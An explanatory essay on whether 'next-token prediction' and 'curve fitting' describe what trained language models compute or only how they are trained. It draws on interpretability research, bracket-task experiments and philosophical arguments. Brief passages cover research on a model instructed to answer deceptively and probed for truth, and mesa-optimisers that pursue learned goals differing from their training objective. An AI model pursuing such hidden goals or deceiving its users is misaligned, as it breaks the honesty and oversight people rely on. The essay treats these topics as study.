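# Do "curve fitting" and "next-token prediction" describe what trained networks do, or only how they are trained?

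## What are "next-token prediction" and "curve fitting"?

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Engineers make a language model by training a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. They change those numbers step by step until the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. This task is called "next-token prediction". "Curve fitting" is an older and more general term from statistics for choosing the numbers in a formula so that its values come close to a set of data.

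Both phrases are also used as criticisms, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has used "curve fitting" this way. People who call a chatbot "just" a next-token predictor, or deep learning "just" curve fitting, usually mean that nothing more interesting happens inside the network. To judge whether they are right, one needs to know what the network consists of, what training does to it, and what counts as evidence about what happens inside it.

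### From text to probabilities

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, sometimes in odd places. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokenizer treated 940 as one token but split 941 into two, "9" and "41". A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use.

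A network's parameters are the numbers that training changes and that stay fixed when people use the model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so each new prompt produces new ones.

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe one pass through it roughly as follows. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers set during training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

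Attention moves information between positions in the text. For the current token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from the tokens with high weights. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. One group of parameters matches the second "Aunt" to the first and directs attention to the word that followed the first. Another determines what the head copies from that word, which makes "Sally" a likely continuation.

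The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one table of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second table and adds the outcome to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x at a given position:

x_mid = x_in + Attention(x_in and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

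After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Because layers only add to the stream, the final score of any token is a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore measure how much a given head directly raised or lowered the score of "Sally".

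### The next-token loss

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down by changing the parameters. For a language model's first and longest stage of training, that quantity is the next-token loss, and training pushes it down. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka sets it out with a text of five tokens, which supplies four exercises: predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The text contains its own answers, so nobody has to label anything. Over N such predictions the loss is

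Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position costs 0.693. If it gave only 0.01, the position costs 4.605. A text made up of just those two predictions has a loss of 2.649, the average. Certainty about the right token costs nothing. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 would pay about 10.8 every time, which is roughly where an untrained network starts.

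Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the probability on the right token always lowers the loss by 0.693, whether the probability goes from 0.5 to 1 or from 0.01 to 0.02. Training therefore rewards a model as much for becoming slightly less wrong about rare and surprising continuations as for becoming sure of the easy ones.

The formula uses only the probabilities of the tokens that occurred. Sebastian Raschka points out that the objective supplies no labels for factual correctness or helpfulness. It also has no term for how the network computes its probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss even if they compute them differently.

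### Fitting a line, and fitting a transformer

Gradient descent is the method used to lower the loss, and a small example shows how it works. We have three data points: y is 2 when x is 1, 3 when x is 2, and 5 when x is 3. We fit a straight line, y = ax + b, whose two parameters, a and b, both start at zero. The line then predicts 0 everywhere, and the average squared error is (4 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 12.7.

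The gradient is the pair of rates at which the error changes in response to small changes in a and b. Here it is about −15.3 for a and −6.7 for b, so raising either one reduces the error, and raising a reduces it faster. The first step moves each parameter by a tenth of its rate, in the direction that reduces the error. This changes a to 1.53 and b to 0.67, and the error drops to about 0.22. A few hundred more steps bring the line close to the best one, which has a at 1.5, b at one third and an error of 0.056. The error never reaches zero because no straight line passes through all three points. The finished line also makes predictions for inputs that were not in the data, such as about 15.3 at x = 10.

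Training a transformer repeats this loop. The program computes the loss on a batch of text, uses an algorithm called backpropagation to find the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss. In that sense, "curve fitting" correctly describes training, whatever the model's size.

Fitting a line and training a transformer differ in how much people decide in advance. Whoever fits a line has already decided that the answer is a line, and can interpret the result, since a is a slope and b is a height. The designers of a transformer decide that vectors will pass through attention and MLPs, but training determines what those parts do with the vectors. Afterwards, no single parameter has an obvious meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, says that people specify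 how models learn but not what they learn. Engineers can forecast the quality of the fit rather well. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the loss depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used. But engineers can forecast how good the predictions will be without knowing how the network will make them.

The function a network computes is the mapping from every possible input to an output, regardless of the steps in between. The learned algorithm is the series of steps and internal representations the trained network uses to produce that output. Suppose one program evaluates 1.5x + ⅓ by multiplying and adding, while another looks up the answer in a table that covers every whole number up to 1,000. The two programs compute the same function on those numbers but use different algorithms. To detect the difference, someone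 would have to try an input outside the table, such as 1,001, or inspect the programs themselves.

### Training and generation

"Next-token prediction" refers to two different procedures, and arguments about it often slide from one to the other.

During training, the whole text is available, so the network predicts the tenth token from the true first nine, even if it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. A mask keeps each position from using later ones, which allows the network to make all its predictions for a text in one pass. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the objective as a sequence of classification problems whose classes are the entries of the vocabulary.

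During generation, there is no document to supply the next token, so the program runs the network on the prompt, picks a token using the resulting probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat is on the". In training, if the document continues with "roof", the network makes its next prediction from "The cat is on the roof", even if it had given "mat" nearly all the probability. In generation, if the program picks "mat", the network makes its later predictions from text that includes "mat". The network's parameters don't change during generation.

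Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token prediction in training must be distinguished from next-token prediction in generation, and they illustrate this with a well-known criticism of language models. If each generated token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 200 in a row right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that only one particular response is correct and that nothing repairs an error. A program that checks the output and backtracks could avoid the problem. More importantly, the calculation is about generation. It assumes that training has already produced a model with an error rate of only 1% per token when the preceding text is correct, and whether training does so is a separate question.

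### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says a model "just predicts the next token" may be making a claim about how engineers trained it, the form of its output, or the process inside it. These claims need to be assessed separately.

As a claim about training, the sentence is true of a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of a corpus. It is incomplete for chatbots, which are trained further on other objectives, a stage known as post-training. Hardly anyone disputes either point.

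As a claim about output, "next-token prediction" holds for chatbots too, because they produce a distribution over one token at a time. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But this fact restricts very little about what text a model can produce or how the model produces it. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. So, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts that a careful planner would write. Similarly, a chess program outputs one move at a time, and nobody can tell from this how far ahead it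 searches.

The dispute is about what happens inside the network. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) raises the sceptical objection to its own experiments that producing statistically plausible continuations is "the only thing the model is doing". The paper answers that its findings concern behaviour and hold whatever the mechanism is. That answer is adequate for the paper's purposes, but it doesn't refute the objection.

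Grzankowski and colleagues object to the word "just" in the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor". They argue that if the aim is to describe a system in the barest terms, one could equally call the model a number cruncher, since it only does arithmetic. Nobody settles for that description because it explains too little, and they think "next-token predictor" often has the same fault. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also argue from changes of purpose, noting that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers developed it as one, but this argument bears mostly on what to call a chatbot. The baseball example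 is stronger because it shows that something remains to be explained after everyone has agreed on the objective and the output.

Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the Redescription Fallacy, which is to infer that a system lacks some capacity because its operations can be described in less impressive terms. For example, a piano can play harmonies even though it is a set of hammers striking strings. Identifying the fallacy removes a bad argument for the sceptical view but, as they make clear, doesn't support the opposite view. They cite a 1981 thought experiment in which Ned Block imagined a machine that holds up its end of any conversation by retrieving replies that a team of people had written in advance. Such a machine could also produce its replies token by token. Millière and Buckner propose treating this kind of retrieval as the default hypothesis about language models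 and seeing whether evidence can refute it.

One narrow version of the process claim is that the network computes at each position only what helps predict the very next token. The way training works counts against this. Later positions draw on the activations at earlier ones through attention, so training on the loss for a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies how models come to represent features that don't help predict the immediate next token, using networks trained on toy functions, the board game Othello and language. It identifies routes by which tokens further ahead shape the representation at the current position. The "next" in "next-token prediction" therefore describes what the loss scores and is a poor guide to how far ahead the useful information lies.

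### Probes and interventions

To learn more about the process, researchers have to examine activations, and they use a few terms to describe what they find. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues set a demanding one, which requires the activation both to predict that the property is present and to affect how the model responds to it. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as a few attention heads and MLPs, that together carry out one task.

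A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to read a property off the activations of the first. For example, they might collect activations from thousands of sentences, half of them about the past, and train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) says its main limitation is that a successful probe doesn't show whether the original model uses the information or only produces it as a by-product.

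An intervention tests whether a network uses a particular activation or component. The researcher changes the activation or removes the component, lets the rest of the computation run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a run on another input. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Italy" to a prompt, but answers "France" when one MLP's output is replaced with its output from a run on a different prompt. Since the original prompt stayed the same, the replaced output must have changed the answer.

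Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to one network and got conflicting answers. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens, to count black shapes on a plain background. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in activations from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same kind of patch, yet copying activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The shape in the copied patch was present in both images, so the activations carried some information about the total. The pattern held in 20 pairs of images. A toy task like this cannot show how often probes mislead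 in large models, but it does show that they can either overstate or understate what a network uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and the researchers had a probe for truth. They split the activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half the data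 and tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. So the probe had picked up some of what the model uses, mixed with much that matters less.

Interventions have weaknesses too. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting an activation to zero or adding noise can put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Later components can also compensate for a removed one, so an unchanged output after a removal is weaker evidence than an output that changes in the specific way researchers predicted.

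## Does the training objective determine the algorithm a network learns?

The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the training text, so very different programs can reach the same loss. Three short programs for a toy task illustrate this.

### Three programs that predict brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if its brackets pair off, each opening bracket with a later closing one, as in "(())" or "()()". There are eight balanced strings of two, four or six brackets. Suppose the training text contains each of the eight equally often, always followed by an end marker, and a program has to predict every symbol from the ones before it.

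Even a perfect program can't predict every symbol with certainty. All eight strings start with "(", but four then close the bracket and four open another, so the best prediction at that point gives each option a probability of ½. After "()", one string in four ends and the other three continue. A program that predicts all these fractions correctly gives "()" a probability of 1 × ½ × ¼, or ⅛, and gives each of the other seven strings ⅛ as well. Its average loss over the 48 symbols in the eight strings is about 0.347, the lowest any program can achieve.

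A lookup table can reach that figure by storing the eight strings, finding the ones that begin with the symbols so far, and counting how often each symbol comes next.

A depth counter can reach it too. This program tracks the depth, which goes up by one at each "(" and down by one at each ")", and the number of symbols so far. Those two numbers are enough to determine the best probabilities. For example, "()(" and "(()" both have three symbols and a depth of one, and after either of them the next symbol is ")" two-thirds of the time. The program stores probabilities for six combinations of length and depth. In every other case, it closes a bracket if the depth is above zero and ends the string if the depth is zero.

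The remaining program keeps a stack of marks, adding one at each "(" and removing the top one at each ")". It uses the height of the stack the way the counter uses the depth, so its loss is also 0.347.

If each program receives the prompt "(((()))", the first seven brackets of an eight-bracket string, the table has no answer because it stores no string that begins this way. The counter is at one and the stack has one mark left, so both of those programs output ")" and then end the string. The table therefore computes a different function from the other two, but neither the training loss nor a test on more strings of up to six brackets would reveal this.

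The counter and the stack compute the same function for every prompt that could begin a balanced string, however long, so testing more of these prompts couldn't tell them apart. But they work differently. After "(((((", the counter holds the number 5 and the stack holds five marks. If the task also included square brackets, a stack could store the kind of each open bracket and so close "([" in the right order, which a counter that stores only the depth couldn't do.

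The loss does rule out some programs. A program that tracked only the number of symbols so far, and not depth, could get a loss no lower than about 0.52. To do better, a program's outputs must depend on depth in some way. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore determines a program's outputs on text like the training text and some of the information it must use, but not its outputs on other text or the steps that produce any of its outputs. The loss constrains real networks even less, because they stop short of the minimum, and two networks with the same average loss can make different mistakes.

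### What networks learn from the same brackets

A person can write all three programs by hand, but gradient descent might always find the same one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Half the training strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training set had no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking either that the numbers are equal or that the brackets nest properly.

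Every network scored at least 99% on new strings of the kinds used in training. On 1,000 strings of the omitted kind, the networks fell into distinct groups. Some accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, while others mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. A small group answered based only on the first symbol.

All 270 networks were trained on the same task and examples. They differed in the number of layers and attention heads, the random starting values, the order of the examples and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, and those with two layers leaned towards it more than those with three. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one- and three-layer networks towards counting. It is therefore hard to say that training just finds the simplest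 rule, since which rule is simplest seems to depend on the network.

The first-symbol group is odd because that rule gives the wrong answer for half of the unbalanced training strings, yet these networks classified the training strings correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, one network can apply different rules to different inputs.

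Networks that followed the nesting rule could also do so in different ways. The researchers found two kinds of attention head that tracked where a string broke the rule. When they forced all attention to spread evenly over the earlier symbols, accuracy on the omitted strings fell in networks with one kind of head and rose in networks with the other. As with the counter and the stack, similar answers came from parts with different roles.

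These networks sorted strings rather than predicting tokens, but Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fitted all the training examples. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. The models again split into two groups on sentences where the rules produce different questions.

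In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the data for the bracket task and trained 100 new networks on each version. On the original data, most networks learned to count, and the networks rejected an average of 31% of the omitted strings. The researchers then added strings that were balanced except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so the additions gave neither rule an advantage in accuracy, yet all 100 networks learned to count and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of each bracket, which mostly had more closing than opening brackets at any point, raised the average to about 50%.

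Wang and Murfet had predicted shifts of this kind from a theory about which of two solutions, A and B, is more probable after n training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives

log(odds of A over B) = n × (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

Here L is a solution's loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the nearby parameters without raising the loss much. If two solutions have equal loss, the first term disappears and the one with the lower coefficient is more probable. With a million examples, a difference of 1 between the coefficients gives odds of about a million to one. However, the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and its application to gradient descent is still a hypothesis. The experiment's results also only partly matched expectations. The strings that favoured nesting were expected to raise the counting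 solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and the nesting solution's fell further.

Changing the objective can also change the learned rule. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe earlier work in which recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, learned to form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Later models, trained on the same data with a more realistic objective, learned the rule based on sentence structure. So the objective helps determine the algorithm, along with the data, the architecture and chance.

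Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even language models with equivalent test loss can behave very differently. In their examples, such models differ in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar prompts, how they learn from examples in a prompt and how well they respond to further training. Ordinary test text comes from the same source as the training text, so testing on it reveals little about these differences. In the bracket example, the table would get a perfect score on a test set with no eight-bracket strings.

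### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how hardware or software carries them out. For the bracket programs, the right probabilities for each prompt belong to the computational level, and the choice between counter and stack belongs to the algorithmic level. Whether a program variable or a pattern of activations holds the depth belongs to the implementation level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same point with flight. Aerodynamics constrains every bird, but different species flap and soar in different patterns.

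In machine learning, one could describe the goal, algorithm and implementation of either the learning process or the network that results from it. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) describes the learning process. One of its examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. The paper describes DQN's goal as getting as much reward as possible, its algorithm as a learning procedure called Q-learning, and its implementation as the choice of network, optimiser and other software. It then considers the complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. This could mean that the goal should have included finding objects, or that the network is the wrong kind for representing them, and these two complaints need different answers.

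Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, accept that describing a network by its training method is useful for choosing how to train one, but they point out that it doesn't show what the network has learned. Q-learning set DQN's parameters, but someone who knows this still doesn't know how the trained network chooses a move. To apply Marr's levels to the trained network, one has to interpret its activations and operations. Otherwise, one can only say that the vectors are the representations and one pass through the layers is the algorithm, which would be equally true of a transformer that counts brackets and one that checks their nesting.

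This difference explains much of the disagreement about "curve fitting". The phrase fairly describes the learning process at the algorithmic level. But gradient descent isn't running when a trained model answers a question, so the phrase can't describe the algorithm the model uses to answer.

Ku and colleagues treat next-token prediction as the computational-level description of the trained model. They do so because people chose the objective, which makes it one of the few things about these systems that anybody understands well, and because it can be used to predict where the models will do badly. But the training objective differs from the function the finished network computes. In the bracket example, the objective doesn't specify how to handle eight-bracket strings, and the table and the counter handle them differently. Hamrick and Mohamed mention a proposal by the neuroscientist Tomaso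 Poggio to make learning a separate level, which would help distinguish the objective from the function.

### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists next-token prediction among the six. The "engineering fact" remark comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022). Shanahan was asking whether a model that solves reasoning problems absent from its training set must be doing more than "just" predicting tokens, and he called it remarkable that next-token prediction is enough to solve such problems.

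Shanahan uses "language model" to mean only the bare predictor, which does nothing until someone builds it into a chatbot or another system. His statement is true under that definition, and the table, the counter and the stack are all next-bracket predictors in the same sense. He also denies that a model cuts and pastes fragments of its training text, and thinks training can plausibly produce a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns.

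He leaves open which algorithm a language model learns. He writes that fully trusting the model's arguments would require reverse engineering it and finding a mechanism whose steps follow the logic of the problem. He also holds that no such mechanism could make the bare model sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. That is a claim about what beliefs require, and it would apply equally to a model that looked up its answers and one that worked them out.

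In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies that he doesn't endorse the view, which many readers attributed to him, that chatbots are nothing more than next-token predictors. He regrets writing that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". The change matters because casting a task as prediction describes only the form of the answer.

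### Play-Doh, WD-40 and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues give two arguments against the word "just". Their argument from change of function, which uses the Play-Doh example, has five steps:

1. What a thing is depends on what its makers optimised it for. This is why a language model is a next-token predictor and not merely a number cruncher.
2. A new use isn't enough to change what a thing is. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and seem to have left the basic product alone since then, so it remains a water displacer.
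3. A new use together with new optimisation is enough. Play-Doh became a toy because its makers also adapted it for play, for example by adding colours.
4. Post-training optimises language models to answer questions, give advice and do other things that users want.
5. A post-trained model is therefore more than a next-token predictor.

The conclusion doesn't cover base models, and Shanahan has a reply for chatbots too. He regards a model trained on human preferences as equivalent to one trained only on text, provided that the text included enough writing of the kind that raters approve of. He also imagines the reverse, where vast numbers of raters, given geological amounts of time, gradually shape a model that outputs random tokens into something comparable to a conventional language model. He concludes that the final product matters more than the process behind it. That weakens step 1, but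 it weakens the sceptic's case just as much, because knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token then doesn't establish what it does either.

The argument from explanatory loss begins with the gene's-eye view in biology, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this leaves out too much. Some stretches of DNA, for example, spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when the copies disrupt the rest of the genome. To understand such a case, a biologist has to consider both selection for copying and selection for a working genome. The biologist David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that are copied, from interactors, the units whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed.

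They think the next-token view of language models has the same fault. It describes how a model assembles a text, one token at a time, but not how the resulting sentences and paragraphs are organised. It leaves out the learned relations among many tokens that allow a model to produce a coherent paragraph. They conclude that a language model is both a next-token predictor and a "token network mapping" device.

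Their main evidence is that attention lets a model use many earlier tokens. But the bracket table also uses every earlier symbol, and it only looks strings up, so a model that uses a long context could be running either kind of algorithm. They also cite features that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found inside a model. This is stronger evidence because it concerns the model's internal representations.

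They also draw a formal parallel between evolution and learning. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a response that succeeds becomes more likely, much as a successful type of organism becomes more common in a population. The parallel fits some kinds of post-training better than the first stage of training, where the training text supplies the correct token, so the program doesn't try out tokens and reward those that work.

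### Optimisation and adaptation

Scott Alexander also turns to evolution in his Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He starts from the claim that natural selection shaped human abilities by their effects on survival and reproduction. But people don't think about reproduction when they solve an equation. They use procedures that a brain built by selection can learn. Biologically minded writers say that organisms execute adaptations and don't aim to maximise their fitness. For example, a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though selection shaped his brain for reproducing.

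Alexander argues by the same reasoning that although next-token training shaped a language model's internals through their effects on prediction, the model's internal steps needn't involve estimating which token is likely to come next. He concludes that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation, because this treats a description of how the system was built as a description of the system's own steps. As evidence he cites Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks, which found geometrical operations on a representation of the position in the line.

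Alexander admits the comparison is "slightly off". Evolution produced the brain's way of learning, but next-token training is itself a way of learning, so the closer comparison is with how the brain learns. He thinks the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, a theory called predictive coding. If so, people are predictors at the same level as language models, but this version of the argument depends on the theory being correct.

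Another difference between training and natural selection supports the sceptic. A language model that solves an equation is still producing probabilities for the next token, which is what training scored, whereas a person who solves one isn't reproducing. Training also acts in far more detail than selection, because it adjusts every parameter separately after each batch of text, while selection works through the number of surviving offspring. One might therefore expect a network's workings to stay closer to its objective than human thought stays to reproduction. The analogy shows that a process can optimise for a goal without building a system that represents that goal, but it can't show how far this has happened in a language model.

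### What a network is for and how it works

A sceptic can also appeal to the selected-effects theory, a standard theory of biological function on which a part's function is whatever explains why selection kept it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this theory to language models and says that the function of a configuration of parameters depends on its role in reducing the loss. On this view, a base model's function is prediction, whatever users do with it.

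Some philosophers use theories of this kind to ask whether a model's words can be about the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is hard to see how training to predict missing words could give a model a function that involves the world. It also discusses replies by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who suggest that post-training can supply such a function by pushing a model's outputs to match the facts, and that a model trained on enough records of a game may learn the game's standards of correctness. The selected-effects theory thus supports Shanahan's description for base models and something like the Play-Doh argument for chatbots.

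The theory doesn't identify an algorithm in either case. Knowing that the heart is for pumping blood doesn't tell us how many chambers it has. Likewise, if training had produced the table, the counter and the stack, all three would be for predicting brackets. The theory also allows a part to have a more specific function than the whole. If training kept a depth counter because tracking depth lowered the loss, the counter is for tracking depth, just as a heart is for pumping even though selection kept hearts because they helped animals reproduce.

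Another objection to nearly every argument in this debate is that showing an objective permits several algorithms doesn't show which one a particular network learned. Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference from "trained on strings" to "can only represent strings", and compare it to concluding that people can represent only sounds because they learn language by hearing it. But they add that whether a given network has learned something richer is an empirical question. A sceptic can accept all of this and still suspect that large language models mostly look things up.

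Knowing what task a network performs isn't enough to tell which algorithm it learned. The textbook method for generating balanced strings with several kinds of bracket uses a stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examined transformers trained to generate such strings, including ones that did so almost perfectly, and found that their attention patterns did not usually look like a stack. It also proved that a two-layer transformer can do the task with attention spread evenly over the earlier symbols. Researchers have to examine a network to find out which method it uses, and they have done this in most detail for small transformers trained on modular addition.

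## Does a trained language model try to maximise next-token probability?

Training searches for parameters that give the training text a high probability, but the finished network doesn't necessarily search for anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the task a system was optimised to perform from any goal the system itself optimises for. For example, a designer may search for a shape that keeps water in a bottle, but the resulting bottle cap doesn't do any searching itself.

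"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition, and so does a chess program that compares lines of play. Behaviour alone can't settle whether a trained network meets it, since one can describe almost any system, even a bottle cap, as if its objective were to behave exactly as it does.

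The design of a language model includes no search of this kind. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, returns a probability for every token without comparing losses. During generation it could not compare them, because the loss depends on the token that actually came next, and there is no such token yet. Some users set the program to pick the most probable token every time. The code that picks the token then does maximise next-token probability, but it is outside the network and runs after the network has produced the probabilities.

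### Reward and loss as training signals

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a system seek reward. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that got the rubbish there, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it, but doesn't automatically create or strengthen any computation about the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

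Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the button is pressed only when rubbish lands in the bin, an agent that aims to bin rubbish scores as well as one that aims to get the button pressed. Turner adds that a similar point applies to loss. In the bracket task, for example, training can strengthen depth-tracking without the network representing the loss at all.

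Turner's test has a rough equivalent for language models. A system that chose its words to keep its own next-token loss low could write "the the the the", since after a few repetitions each new token is almost certain. Training never rewards this, because the training text is fixed and the network can't make it easier to predict. Base models sometimes fall into loops, especially when the program always picks the most likely token. But repetitive text usually continues repetitively, so a model that only continues text in the usual way would also loop.

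Turner restricts the essay's argument to one family of reinforcement-learning methods and accepts that reward can become an agent's target. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, an objection discussed in the online thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Part of this disagreement is about what "target" refers to. A learning algorithm can aim at reward in the sense that its updates increase reward, while the agent it produces aims at something else.

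The strongest reply to Turner is that training can produce a system that does pursue an objective, because searching for good options is often an effective way to do a task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser. They cite TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent designed to search over future states, and suggest that a flexible enough network could learn to do something similar on its own. There is some evidence that networks can learn to plan. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) cites research that identified planning circuits in a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

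However, a learned objective need not match the training objective. If an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red, it might learn to seek red things, and would then ignore a blue door. So even a language model that performs a search might be searching for something other than high next-token probability. Whether a particular model pursues anything, and what, is an empirical question. Most of the evidence is about whether models prepare for tokens beyond the next one, which is a more modest question.

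### How the loss rewards preparation

Although each term of the next-token loss scores one prediction, training adjusts the network using all of them together. Write θᵢ for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The network uses the same parameters everywhere, so the full gradient adds up the effects of every use:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

For a text with three predictions, this sum has six terms. Three connect a position to its own loss, and the other three connect an earlier position to a later loss through attention. Those other three can strengthen a computation that only helps predict tokens after the next one.

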